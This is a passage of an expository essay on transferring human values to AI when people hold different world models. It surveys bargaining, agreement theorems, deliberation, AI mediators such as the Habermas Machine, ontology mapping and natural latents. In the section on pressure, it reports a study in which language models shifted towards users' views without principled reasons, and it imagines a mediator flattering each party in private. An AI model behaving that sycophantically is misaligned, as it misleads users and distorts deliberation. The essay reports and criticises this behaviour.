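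The method also works without a shared ontology. Each party can describe the world with its own set of states, as long as everyone agrees on which actions the AI can take and which observations it can make. This is a big advantage over merging. But Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Real farmers who discovered that they were equally confident of opposite things should become less confident. If one had seen a survey that the other hadn't, they should share it before they bet.

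The main objection is that the method settles bets and doesn't pursue fairness. Suppose that after the water has gone east, the AI finds a small spring. It can give the whole spring to one farmer, who would value it at 1, or split it between the two, who would each value their share at 0.6. With equal weights, sharing scores 0.6 and giving it all to one farmer scores 0.5. With weights of 0.9 for the eastern farmer and 0.1 for the other, sharing still scores 0.6, but giving it all to the eastern farmer scores 0.9. The other farmer, who already has no water, gets none of the spring either because he was wrong about the dam.

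He would have accepted these terms beforehand because he expected to win, and some people will think that is enough to justify them. But the promised gains were partly an illusion, since each farmer expected 0.9 from the spring and together they could never have received more than 1.2. By the no-betting test, their agreement does not justify shifting the weights. The losing side may also refuse to honour the deal, and Critch and Russell accept that such contracts depend on the parties' continued willingness to uphold them.

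Critch doesn't claim that Pareto optimality is enough. A policy that serves one person and ignores everybody else is also Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights. Each party has to do at least as well with a deal as without one, so each has a motive to exaggerate how well they would do without it. They may also misreport their beliefs.

The designers could keep the weights fixed and still use each person's own beliefs. The farmers would then share the spring, but the AI would give up bets that both of them wanted to make, which violates the Pareto principle when judged by their own beliefs. Shifting weights seem acceptable for a contract between two well-informed companies, but they are much harder to defend for a whole population, because the people with the least access to good information would steadily lose influence over everything else. Suppose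 the Ngāti Naho expected crashes on the new road and the engineers didn't. If the road turned out to be safe, the Ngāti Naho would have less say over what happened to the swamp, although a low crash rate is no evidence about how much the swamp matters to them.

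## Reaching one model by deliberation

Deliberation can change people's world models, whereas the designers of a merging rule have to take the models as they are, even when they contradict each other. If people come to agree about what causes what, nobody has to vote on causal arrows or average probabilities. The two farmers, each sure that the dam would send the water his way, would also stop wanting to gamble on the dam.

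Bill's valve theory of the thermostat and his housemate's feedback theory are incompatible, so methods for combining compatible models can't merge them. But Bill and his housemate can test the theories by timing how long the furnace takes to warm the house. Suppose it takes 40 minutes to go from 60°F to 68°F with the dial at 68. With the dial at 85, the same warming should take about 32 minutes if the valve theory is right and little heat leaks out, or 40 minutes again if the feedback theory is right.

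Say Bill starts 90% sure of the valve theory and his housemate gives it 10%. They turn the dial to 85, the house takes 40 minutes, and both accept that this result is 20 times as likely under the feedback theory. Bill's odds on the valve theory fall from 9:1 to 9:20, a probability of 31%, and his housemate's probability falls to about 0.6%. After another trial with the same result, Bill's probability is about 2%.

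They could start far apart because they agreed on what each result would mean and because Bill gave the feedback theory some probability from the beginning. He would have given no probability to a theory he had never heard of. Conversation can introduce him to such a theory, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much probability he should then give it.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

People often have no experiment to run and can only compare opinions. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that under strong assumptions this is enough for them to agree. If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. People have this common knowledge if they tell each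 other their probabilities and trust each other.

One of Aumann's examples can be adapted to the farmers. Four kinds of rock could lie under the valley, A, B, C or D, and both farmers initially think them equally likely. The water will go east if the rock is A or D. The eastern farmer's test shows whether the rock is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. The western farmer's test shows only whether the rock is D. The rock is in fact A.

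1. The eastern farmer's test leaves A and B, so he puts the chance of the water going east at 1/2. The western farmer's test leaves A, B and C, so he puts it at 1/3.
2. They tell each other these figures. The western farmer learns nothing, because his neighbour would have said 1/2 whichever pair he had found. The eastern farmer learns that the rock isn't D, which he already knew.
3. The eastern farmer therefore says 1/2 again, and this time his neighbour does learn something. If the rock were C, the eastern farmer's test would have shown C or D, the figure of 1/3 would have ruled out D, and he would now be certain that the water would go west. So the rock must be A or B, and the western farmer moves to 1/2 as well.

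The farmers reach agreement without telling each other their test results. The theorem's proof is short. When their figures are common knowledge, both farmers know that the truth lies in a certain set of possibilities, and the eastern farmer's figure would be the same wherever in that set the truth lay. His figure is therefore also the probability of the event given the whole set, and by the same reasoning so is his neighbour's. Both probabilities come from the same prior and the same set, so they must be equal.

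Real people may not have a common prior. Harsanyi argued in later work that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs, which amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, and that one might take his theorem as evidence against Harsanyi's view. He thought this evidence inconclusive, because people may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. But he saw little sense in reconciling people's probabilities if their priors differ.

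For value transfer, the bigger obstacle is that the theorem requires both people to use the same set of possible states, and people with different ontologies don't. In the Ngāti Naho's model, states of the world can differ in whether the taniwha Karutahi is angry, but the road engineers presumably have no prior for its anger. If somebody tells them that crashes have become more likely because Karutahi is angry, they can still learn something about crashes, since the speaker may have watched that road for decades. But they can't work out what the speaker would have said in each possible state, as the western farmer did with his neighbour. A larger set of states could combine both ontologies, but everyone would then need the same prior over it, and reaching that shared prior is most of what the deliberation was supposed to achieve.

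Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee a shared world model, because people who agree on every probability can still disagree about causes. To settle that disagreement, they would also have to compare their predictions about interventions, such as what would happen to the harvest if peacekeepers stopped the fighting.

### Repeated averaging

Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's model of rational consensus, from 1981, doesn't need common priors. Each person decides how much weight to give everyone's opinion, including their own, with weights that add up to one. Everyone then replaces their probability with the weighted average:

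new pᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₙpₙ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. They repeat this until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the eastern farmer gives his own opinion a weight of 0.8 and his neighbour's 0.2, while the western farmer gives himself 0.6 and his neighbour 0.4. Their probabilities that the water will go east develop like this:

| Round | Eastern farmer | Western farmer |
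|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The gap shrinks by 60% each time, and both end up at 0.63.

With fixed weights, a group will converge on one figure if everyone gives some weight to their own opinion and a chain of respect links each person to every other. The chain can be indirect, as when a villager gives no weight to a climatologist but some to a teacher, who gives some to the climatologist. But two factions that give each other no weight may settle on different figures, and two farmers who each trust only the other will swap opinions forever. If one person listens to nobody while everyone else is linked to him by a chain, the group converges on his opinion, which makes him a dictator.

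This amounts to a merging rule. The final 0.63 is a weighted average of the eastern farmer's original 0.9 and his neighbour's original 0.1, with weights of two thirds and one third that depend only on how much the farmers trust each other. Like other weighted averaging, this method doesn't preserve independence. It also doesn't combine the farmers' evidence. If each farmer started at 0.5 and then saw a separate piece of evidence that raised his probability to 0.75, averaging would leave them at 0.75, while sharing the evidence would take them to 0.9.

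### Discussing one claim at a time

Lehrer and Wagner treat one probability at a time and ignore how people's beliefs fit together. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, considers groups that discuss several connected claims, each of which a person either accepts or rejects. He asks how people's judgements after a discussion could depend on everyone's judgements before it, and sets out five conditions:

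- Universal domain: the discussion can start from any combination of consistent and complete judgements.
- Rational co-domain: everyone's judgements are still consistent and complete afterwards.
- Consensus preservation: if everybody agrees about everything beforehand, they still do afterwards.
- Minimal relevance: for each person, there is at least one case in which changing their own earlier judgements would change their later ones.
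- Systematicity: a person's later judgement on a claim depends only on people's earlier judgements on that same claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The only kind of discussion that meets all five is one in which nobody ever changes their mind.

For causal graphs, this follows from Bradley and colleagues' theorem about merging. Suppose the three famine experts discuss one arrow at a time. Expert 1's graph after the discussion is the output of some rule applied to all three earlier graphs. If that rule meets the theorem's other conditions, it must always return the same person's graph. If that person were Expert 2 or 3, Expert 1's earlier beliefs would never affect the result, which would violate minimal relevance. So that person must be Expert 1, and the discussion leaves her graph unchanged. The same is true of the other two experts.

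List considers dropping each condition in turn. If people start out with enough in common, they can all defer to the majority without contradicting themselves, but groups usually deliberate because they don't have that much in common. Allowing people to suspend judgement helps very little, because each person can then only drop beliefs, keeping those that everyone in some fixed circle of peers already shares. Without minimal relevance, each person may adopt the views of an opinion leader, which could be sensible if the leader is an expert but is also what happens when propaganda succeeds. Dropping consensus preservation also helps little, at least when the claims are somewhat more closely connected.

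That leaves systematicity, which List thinks is the best condition to give up. People have to discuss connected claims together. His example is a panel of three climate experts who consider whether emissions are above a certain level, whether emissions above that level would cause a certain amount of warming, and whether that warming will happen. One expert accepts all three claims, another accepts only the claim about the level of emissions, and the third accepts only the claim about their effect. If they all adopt the majority view on the level of emissions and on their effect, and draw the conclusion, all three will expect the warming, although two of them didn't before.

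This has the same drawbacks as merging rules that give up independence. The order in which the panel settles claims can affect the result, and people can gain by lying. The expert who accepts only the claim about emissions may not want her colleagues to expect the warming. If she pretends to think that emissions are below the level, a majority will reject the claim about emissions, and nobody will have to conclude that the warming is coming. A chairperson could get a similar result by having the panel settle the question of warming first.

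New evidence offers another way out, because it bears differently on different claims. Bill's timing of the furnace should move people towards the feedback theory and away from the valve theory, whatever they believed before, and systematicity doesn't allow that. The theorem therefore matters mostly for discussions in which people can rely only on each other's verdicts on separate claims. A facilitator would do better to show the group whole causal graphs and the evidence that bears on them.

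### Deliberative polls

After a good discussion, people may still want different things but have a clearer idea of what they disagree about. List calls this meta-agreement. In a debate about energy, for example, people might learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They can then place the three options in a row, with gas in the middle. Someone who cares most about the environment will rank them wind, gas, coal, and someone who cares most about cost will rank them coal, gas, wind. Someone in between will put gas first, but nobody who thinks in these terms will put it last.

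Rankings of this kind are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite in the row and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. When everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same row, majority votes can't form a cycle. Similarly, majority votes on causal arrows can't form a cycle when people's opinions line up.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured this in nine deliberative polls that covered thirteen issues. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to rival experts. Then they interview everyone again. The researchers found the row that fitted the largest share of participants' rankings and compared this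 share before and after. (The share is never close to zero. With four options and no ties, some row will always fit at least a third of people.)

Averaged over all thirteen issues, the share rose by 10 percentage points. The increase depended on how much public attention an issue had already received:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
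| Low | 7 | 49% | +14 points |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | +12 points |
| High | 3 | 75% | −1 point |

The largest change came in New Haven, where 132 people discussed how far towns in the area should share their property-tax revenue. The options ranged from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing. The proportion of people whose rankings fitted one row rose from 52% to 80%, though their first choices were still about as spread out as before. Across the thirteen issues, agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, so the increase in shared structure didn't come from people coming to want the same thing.

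The New Haven poll also included an experiment in which half of the participants discussed the local airport before revenue sharing, and the other half did the reverse. In both halves, the increase for revenue sharing came largely or entirely while people were discussing it, so the discussion itself probably caused the increase.

People might still have copied the rankings of politicians they liked without learning how the options differed. To check, List and colleagues split participants by how many factual questions they got right at the end. The share rose by 15 points among those who knew more and by 5 among those who knew less. On the three issues that had received the most attention beforehand, it fell by 11 points among those who knew less. These results support the idea that learning was responsible, but participants were not randomly assigned to learn more, and those who did may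 have differed in other ways.

Placing coal, gas and wind in a row requires some shared beliefs about what each does, so these results are encouraging for a deliberated model. But the evidence is indirect, because participants ranked options and answered factual questions, and two people can produce the same ranking from different causal models. One might put gas between coal and wind because of carbon emissions and another because of soot. In eight of the thirteen cases, the best-fitting row also changed during the weekend, so people weren't just discovering an existing structure.

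### The Habermas Machine

The first large test of an AI mediator came from a team at Google DeepMind and several universities. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, reported experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They called their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A session went like this:

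1. Usually five people privately wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a simulated election selected the best.
3. The participants ranked the selected statements and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used these criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants ranked those too.

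Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had been trained and were paid for good results, but they were not professionals. About two thirds of participants preferred the winning revised statement to the original winner.

The participants' own positions also moved. The difference between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other grew by about eight percentage points during the sessions. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%, though participants in that set reported no change in their view in 60% of rounds.

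All of these figures concern statements and positions, not causal models. In a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, the share who thought the country should try to reduce its number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Some of those who agreed may have thought that prison turns minor offenders into serious ones, and others that it costs too much. An AI couldn't infer from their agreement alone whether they would favour cheaper prisons. Tessler and colleagues also point out that someone may endorse a group statement as a fair account of a continuing disagreement. The trial gave people little new evidence about causes, because it left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly, and the machine doesn't check facts.

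People in a comparison group read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their positions did not converge. This makes it harder to explain the shift as an exchange of information, because if participants had mainly been learning facts from one another, reading the original opinions should have had some effect. Perhaps the machine organised the information better, or people found it easier to move towards a well-written compromise. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would bring people closer to a shared world model.

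Later work has mostly concerned the purpose and design of AI mediation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that researchers have published many demonstrations of language models in deliberation but relatively few measurements of how well they work. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports two criticisms from 2025. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine opinions already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for.

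*Habermolt* (2026) uses AI representatives to deliberate for people, so that participants don't have to read, write and keep coming back as a discussion develops. This may be useful for reaching decisions, but it gives up the main advantage of deliberation for value transfer. If Bill's representative is persuaded of the feedback theory, Bill himself still holds the valve theory. The representative would also need an accurate version of Bill's world model before it could argue on his behalf.

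### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, goes further in this direction. An AI would predict what people would want if they were smarter, better informed and had grown up together for longer, and it would act on those wishes only where they converge. Because the deliberation is imaginary, it takes up nobody's time, and its participants can have evidence that no real group has.

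Yudkowsky's proposal relies on those imaginary people agreeing about enough to guide an AI. More knowledge and faster thinking should remove disagreements that come from missing evidence or mistakes, but they may not remove differences in people's priors or in which variables people use. Growing up together might remove those differences by giving people common concepts and starting assumptions, but the outcome could then depend on whose home they grew up in. If their wishes don't converge on a question, the AI has no deliberated model to use for it, and even if they do, real people may not recognise the result. A deliberated model gets its authority from people actually accepting it, and the proposal replaces that acceptance with a prediction about what they would accept.

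Deliberative polls raise a milder version of this problem. A few hundred people may spend a weekend improving their models, but millions of others keep the models they had. Organisers can say the sample shows what the public would think under better conditions, which is a reasonable basis for advising a government. But an AI that used the sample's model for everyone would misread the values of people who never attended.

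### Pressure, order and missing variables

People in a discussion may also agree for bad reasons, such as giving in to the majority or to the most confident speaker. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a study of these effects, stresses that homogenization, polarization and domination depend on how organisers design the discussion. Private writing, as in the Habermas Machine, removes some of this pressure because nobody has to contradict anyone in person. Tessler and colleagues also found no sign that people moved towards the majority just because they had seen more statements leaning towards its view.

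An AI mediator can add another kind of pressure, because language models trained on people's approval tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) reports a small test of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, using questions about contested values. Both models tended to shift towards the user's view and scored low on whether they had principled reasons for shifting. A mediator with this habit could tell Bill in private that his theory makes sense, tell his housemate the same about hers, and then write a statement vague enough for both to accept.

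Organisers can deal with order effects by running several groups, each taking the topics in a different order. If the groups arrive at similar causal graphs, the order probably didn't matter much. If they don't, the organisers should report several models instead of picking one.

Losing a minority's variables is harder to detect. The Habermas Machine did well on one measure of fairness to minorities. People on the losing side made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But this measure places each text on a single scale from agreement to disagreement. A member of the Ngāti Naho might object to a highway because it would destroy the lair of the taniwha Karutahi. A revised statement might then say that the road should respect local concerns. That statement would score as closer to the objector's position even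 though it leaves out the taniwha.

Some variables should disappear during deliberation. If Bill becomes convinced that the dial doesn't control how fast the furnace heats, he no longer needs the link between them. But the designers have to find out whether a person dropped a variable because an argument persuaded them or because nobody else would talk about it. They can list everyone's variables before the discussion and afterwards ask each person privately about any that are missing.

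### Agreement on words and agreement on causes

In Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025), a couple argue about sunscreen. Alice thinks people should wear it every day. Bob cites studies that trace most of the risk of deadly skin cancer to sunburn in childhood. Alice also thinks that if Bob cared about her, he would listen without quibbling over statistics, while Bob hates feeling forced into things and has an almost religious belief that the sun is good. They could easily agree to use sunscreen on hot days without resolving these underlying differences. The essay proposes that they each write out their whole model in a precise form, with an AI suggesting changes for them to accept or refuse. It illustrates this method without testing it, but it identifies the problem well.

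The most direct sign that people agree on causes is that their predictions about interventions have converged. Bill and his housemate may both sign a statement that they should leave the dial at 68. A facilitator should then ask each of them, separately, how long the house would take to warm up with the dial at 85. If Bill says 32 minutes and his housemate says 40, they agree on the statement but not on how the heating works. As in a consensus test, the questions should be ones on which the original models differed, and the facilitator should ask them before and after the discussion.

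Borderline cases can test how much a group really agrees, just as they help to check what variables mean before a merger. If a group agrees that the water should be divided fairly, the facilitator can ask what that means for a farmer who arrives next year, or for one who wastes half his share. If members give conflicting answers, they hadn't agreed on much.

Someone who has changed their model can usually also say what changed it, as Bill can with the 40 minutes. A participant who can only say that the group's statement sounded reasonable may have agreed because they were tired, polite or outnumbered, so it would be worth asking them the same questions again a few weeks later.

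Deliberation can be working even if people still disagree about what to do. In the deliberative polls, people came to see the options in more similar ways while agreeing slightly less about which was best. It is more suspicious when a group suddenly agrees on a decision but its members' predictions remain as far apart as before. The facilitator should then record the separate models along with the decision, because an AI given only the decision will wrongly predict what people want when circumstances change.

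## Translating each person's values separately

If people still have different world models after a discussion, an AI can keep the models separate and translate each person's values from their own model. This doesn't require a single human model, so the theorems about merging causal graphs don't apply. But the designers have to repeat the work for every person.

### One person at a time

For Bill, who holds the valve theory of the thermostat, and his housemate, who holds the feedback theory, the procedure has five steps:

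1. Model the person. The designers find out which variables Bill uses, what he thinks causes what, and which variables he cares about.
2. Find a map φ from the states of the AI's model to those of Bill's.
3. Carry the values across by computing U∘φ. The AI predicts the results of its actions with its own model, then scores those results with Bill's translated values.
4. Test the translation on Bill.
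5. Start again with the housemate, from her variables and not from Bill's.

Designers need the test even when a translation looks right in every ordinary situation. Bill feels that turning the dial up high is sinful. In his model, a high setting burns fuel faster and warms the house sooner, so he has never had to say whether he objects to the waste or to the impatience. In the AI's model, the furnace burns fuel at the same rate and takes just as long to bring the room to 68°F whether the dial is at 68 or 85. If Bill objects to waste, turning the dial to 85 and back down before the room passes 68°F is harmless, but if he objects to impatience, it may still be wrong. The designers have to find cases like this, where two plausible translations disagree, and ask Bill which one he meant. He should be free to answer that he meant neither.

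When the AI translates each person's values separately, a mistake in translating Bill's values doesn't affect his housemate, whereas a variable missing from a merged model is missing for everyone. The AI can also take a weighted sum of the translated values, but it will then evaluate gambles using its own probabilities, so it may refuse one that everyone wanted.

### How de Blanc chooses the map

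Step 2 is the hard one. De Blanc proposes choosing φ by comparing how the two models behave. In his models, the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent senses something. A table T for each action gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a table A gives the probability of each sensation in each state.

The names of the states play no part in the comparison. De Blanc looks for φ together with a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. With O₀ as the old model and O₁ as the new one, a good pair should satisfy two conditions:

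- φ⁻¹T₀φ ≈ T₁ for every action. Translating a new state into the old model, acting there and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly.
- A₀φ ≈ A₁. A new state and its old counterpart should lead the agent to expect the same sensations.

The same must hold with the two models swapped. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution substitutes for another. His program repeatedly adjusts the two maps to reduce the sum of the mismatches.

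De Blanc's corridor example shows how rough the best available match can be. The agent believed the corridor had four squares, but it has five. If the agent steps right from the middle square, the new model puts it on the fourth square with certainty. The route through the old model splits the middle square about evenly between old squares 2 and 3, moves each of these one step right, and translates back. This gives a probability of only 0.36 for the fourth square, 0.14 for the middle and 0.50 for the right-hand end. Even without a step, mapping the middle square to the old model and back returns it to itself with a probability of only 0.28. De Blanc's observation that the round trip nearly recovers the starting point does hold for the two ends. The search for a match also got stuck in different places from different starting points, and he kept the best of ten runs.

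Ignoring names helps when comparing people, who use the same word for different things. But de Blanc assumes that the sensors and possible actions stay fixed, which is reasonable for one agent that changes its world model but not for a person and an AI. The designers would have to restrict the comparison to things both can do and observe, such as turning a dial and reading a thermometer. De Blanc also calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

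Errors in a person's model cause a further problem. De Blanc expects his two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. But the valve theory describes the furnace badly, and a search for matching predictions will rely on Bill's errors to work out what he means. In his model, a high setting makes the furnace run harder, while in the AI's model it makes the furnace run longer. The best match for Bill's "running hard" could therefore be the AI's "running for a long time". If Bill worried that a furnace running hard might crack, the AI would then avoid long, gentle heating.

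### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when a person can be sure that a map exists, whatever the AI's model looks like inside. Their answer depends on two properties of a latent variable, and a gas in a sealed container illustrates both.

Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in two samples of the gas, taken from well-separated parts of the container. The samples are related, because if one is hot the other will be too. But once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one sample from the details of the other. A latent variable that explains all the dependence between the observables in this way is called a mediator. Temperature is also redundant, meaning that we can work it out from either sample alone. A latent variable with both properties is called a natural latent.

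Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. They prove it with diagrams, but the case of two observables has a short direct argument. Let Λ be a mediator, and let Λ′ be redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

1. Fix the value of Λ. The two samples are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Two quantities that always match can be independent only if neither of them varies.
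3. So once Λ has a fixed value, Λ′ does as well. In other words, Λ′ is a function of Λ.

Suppose a person wants the gas to be at 20°C. The AI may have no variable for temperature. It may instead track the average energy of the molecules or something far more complicated. As long as its latent variable explains why the two samples are alike, there is a function g that gives the temperature for each value of that variable. This function serves the same purpose as de Blanc's φ, and it maps from the AI's model to the person's, which is the direction needed.

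The second theorem states when a person can count on this. Suppose the person and the AI make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. The person's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's if and only if the person's variable is natural. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. The "only if" part uses the fact that X₁ is itself a mediator, since someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. An AI could therefore use X₁ as its latent variable, and then the person's variable would have to be a function of X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂. The guarantee therefore requires the person's variable to be redundant, meaning that it can be recovered from either observable.

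Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorems allow for error. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches will usually have the same majority. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where a fair toss has one bit. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

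Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. With values, too, a small average error can hide a large error in a few cases. An average of 0.01 bits could mean complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question in one case out of a hundred, and those may be the cases the person worries about most.

### Mistaken people

The second theorem assumes that both parties agree on the probabilities of the observables, but mistaken people don't agree with the AI on these. With the dial at 85, Bill expects the house to take 32 minutes to warm up and the AI expects 40, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any latent variable that Bill uses to connect the dial with the warming time.

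But the agreement has to cover only the chosen observables. If Bill has thermometers at both ends of a room, he and the AI can agree about how the readings are related even if they disagree about the furnace, so his wish for a warm room translates safely. The proof doesn't need full agreement even about the readings. It uses the AI's expectation that the two will match, so Bill could be quite wrong about how often the room is warm.

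The guarantee fails when someone wrongly believes that two signs go together. Suppose a patient believes that every illness is hot or cold by nature, and that this nature shows both in the symptoms and in which remedies work. For the patient, the illness's heat is redundant, because either kind of evidence reveals it. If the AI's model contains no such link between symptoms and remedies, nothing in that model has to correspond to the illness's heat, even though the patient may care about it a great deal.

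### Health, dignity and sacredness

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are mostly gases, coins and dice. One can also apply their two conditions to things people care about more, but the results are judgements rather than theorems.

Whether somebody is alive comes close to being a natural latent, since breathing, pulse and movement each reveal it. Parts of health probably qualify too, such as a serious infection, which shows up in a person's blood, temperature and energy. "Overall health" is more doubtful, because a blood test won't reveal a bad knee. Long records can help, just as 500 rolls of a die are better evidence of its bias than a single roll. Over six months, someone's mood on odd-numbered days might give the same picture as their mood on even-numbered days. But if one bad day causes the next, a general level of health or depression won't explain all the dependence between the two halves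 of the record.

Dignity looks worse. If a nurse leaves a patient undressed in a corridor for ten minutes, the patient has suffered an indignity that may leave no other trace in the week's records. The indignity isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from either of two separate parts of the evidence. People also disagree about what counts as an indignity, even when they agree about what happened.

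Sacredness is a more awkward case because a closely related variable, "people hold this swamp sacred", could well be a natural latent over the community's stories, place names, where people refuse to build and how they behave near the swamp. But the Ngāti Naho objected that the highway would destroy the lair of a taniwha, not that it would change their opinion of the swamp. An AI that translated their concern into the nearest natural latent might drain the swamp as long as the stories about it were protected.

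A translation can still be possible when the conditions fail. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model the AI could have. A particular AI trained on human writing may still have a good variable for dignity, but the designers have to check that it does. Wentworth and Lorell note that even with a natural latent, the two parties still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

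Separate translation is less necessary where natural latents do exist. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so people who agree about the observables have equivalent variables, and one map works for all of them. For example, an AI has little need for a separate concept of temperature for each member of a household.

### Networks of subjective causal models

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems concern predictions about what people will observe. A person who wants an AI to act also needs a translation that preserves the effects of actions. Causal abstraction, which maps a detailed causal model to a coarser one, provides a standard for this. The map is interventionally consistent if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model.

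In D'Acunto and Battiloro's framework, two people can communicate if their causal models share an interventionally consistent abstraction. Neither has to adopt the other's variables. Bill and a feedback theorist could share a coarse model in which turning up the dial eventually warms a cold house. Both would accept its predictions, and they could use it to discuss whether to heat the house, but not how quickly the house will warm up, because the model leaves out the speed.

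The condition is easy to meet if the shared model is coarse enough. If the model has only one variable, interventions can produce almost no conflicting results. The important question is therefore whether the model still represents the things a person values.

D'Acunto and Battiloro work through an example with a chain of three people, A, B and C, who have three, five and three variables. A could be a patient, B a doctor and C a hospital manager. The patient and doctor share one summary variable, the severity of the illness, which covers two of the patient's variables (pain and tiredness) and three of the doctor's. The doctor and manager share another, the expected length of stay, which covers three of the doctor's variables and two of the manager's. Only one of the doctor's variables, say the risk of complications, contributes to both summaries.

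The manager learns about the patient through both summaries. The patient's third variable, perhaps a fear of losing her independence, stays in her own model. Some information about her other two variables is lost too. If severity is the average of pain and tiredness, and her pain rises by two points while her tiredness falls by two, the doctor sees no change. When the doctor translates severity back into his own variables, he has to fill in the missing detail, and D'Acunto and Battiloro warn that the reconstruction is not guaranteed to be perfect. What the manager learns also depends on which people the information passes through. If the patient's daughter knew the manager, he might hear about the patient's fear of losing her independence but nothing about the complications.

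An AI should translate each person's values directly from that person wherever it can, because a community leader, a doctor or an AI representative who speaks for them adds another filter. A merged model, or one reached through deliberation, can also act as a filter, since everyone's values have to pass through it.

Whole networks can still agree in a limited sense. D'Acunto and Battiloro define a global section as an assignment of one probability distribution to each person, over that person's own variables, so that the summaries of every linked pair match. In the hospital, the patient and the doctor would have to agree about severity, and the doctor and the manager about the length of stay. A global description of the system exists only if every linked pair agrees in this way. Even then, it isn't a single model that could replace everyone's. The patient's fear of losing her independence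 can take any value without affecting the agreement, because nobody else's model includes it.

### Learning the maps from data

D'Acunto and Battiloro mostly take the maps between models as given, but two follow-ups try to learn them. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026) uses only the covariances of each model's variables (how much they vary and move together). The method doesn't need the causal graphs, experimental data, or simultaneous observations from the different parties. It assumes that the variables follow normal distributions and that each coarse variable is a linear combination of detailed ones.

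Before looking for a map, the method checks whether one is possible. Every set of covariances has eigenvalues, which here are the variances along uncorrelated directions. For each coarse eigenvalue κᵢ, in increasing order, a suitable map can exist only if

λᵢ ≤ κᵢ ≤ λᵢ₊ₗ₋ₕ

where the λs are the detailed model's eigenvalues in increasing order, l is the number of detailed variables and h the number of coarse ones. If a model with three variables has eigenvalues 1, 2 and 5, a coarser model with two variables needs one eigenvalue between 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 5. A model with eigenvalues 3 and 4 can't be a summary of it.

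The researchers tested their method on artificial networks of ten models, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. It found no false links, and with up to 100 restarts for each pair it found nearly all the real ones. But they specified in advance which detailed variables belonged to which coarse variable. For a person and an AI, that means already knowing which of the AI's variables make up the person's idea of health, and working that out is a large part of the pointers problem. The true map was also harder to recover when the summary was very coarse, such as twelve variables reduced to two, because many maps then fit the data.

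*Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) extends the approach to mixtures of causal models, which can represent mechanisms that change with the context. It also gives conditions under which a global section exists, and under which repeated exchange between neighbours will reach one. The researchers tested the method on a trading system with five artificial agents, based on real returns from industry portfolios. It recovered the network with high precision, but they had built that network themselves, so the result is not evidence about people. According to the 2026 paper, real-world applications of the whole approach are still largely lacking, and the shape of a network can by itself rule out a global section.

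### Inferring concepts and values together

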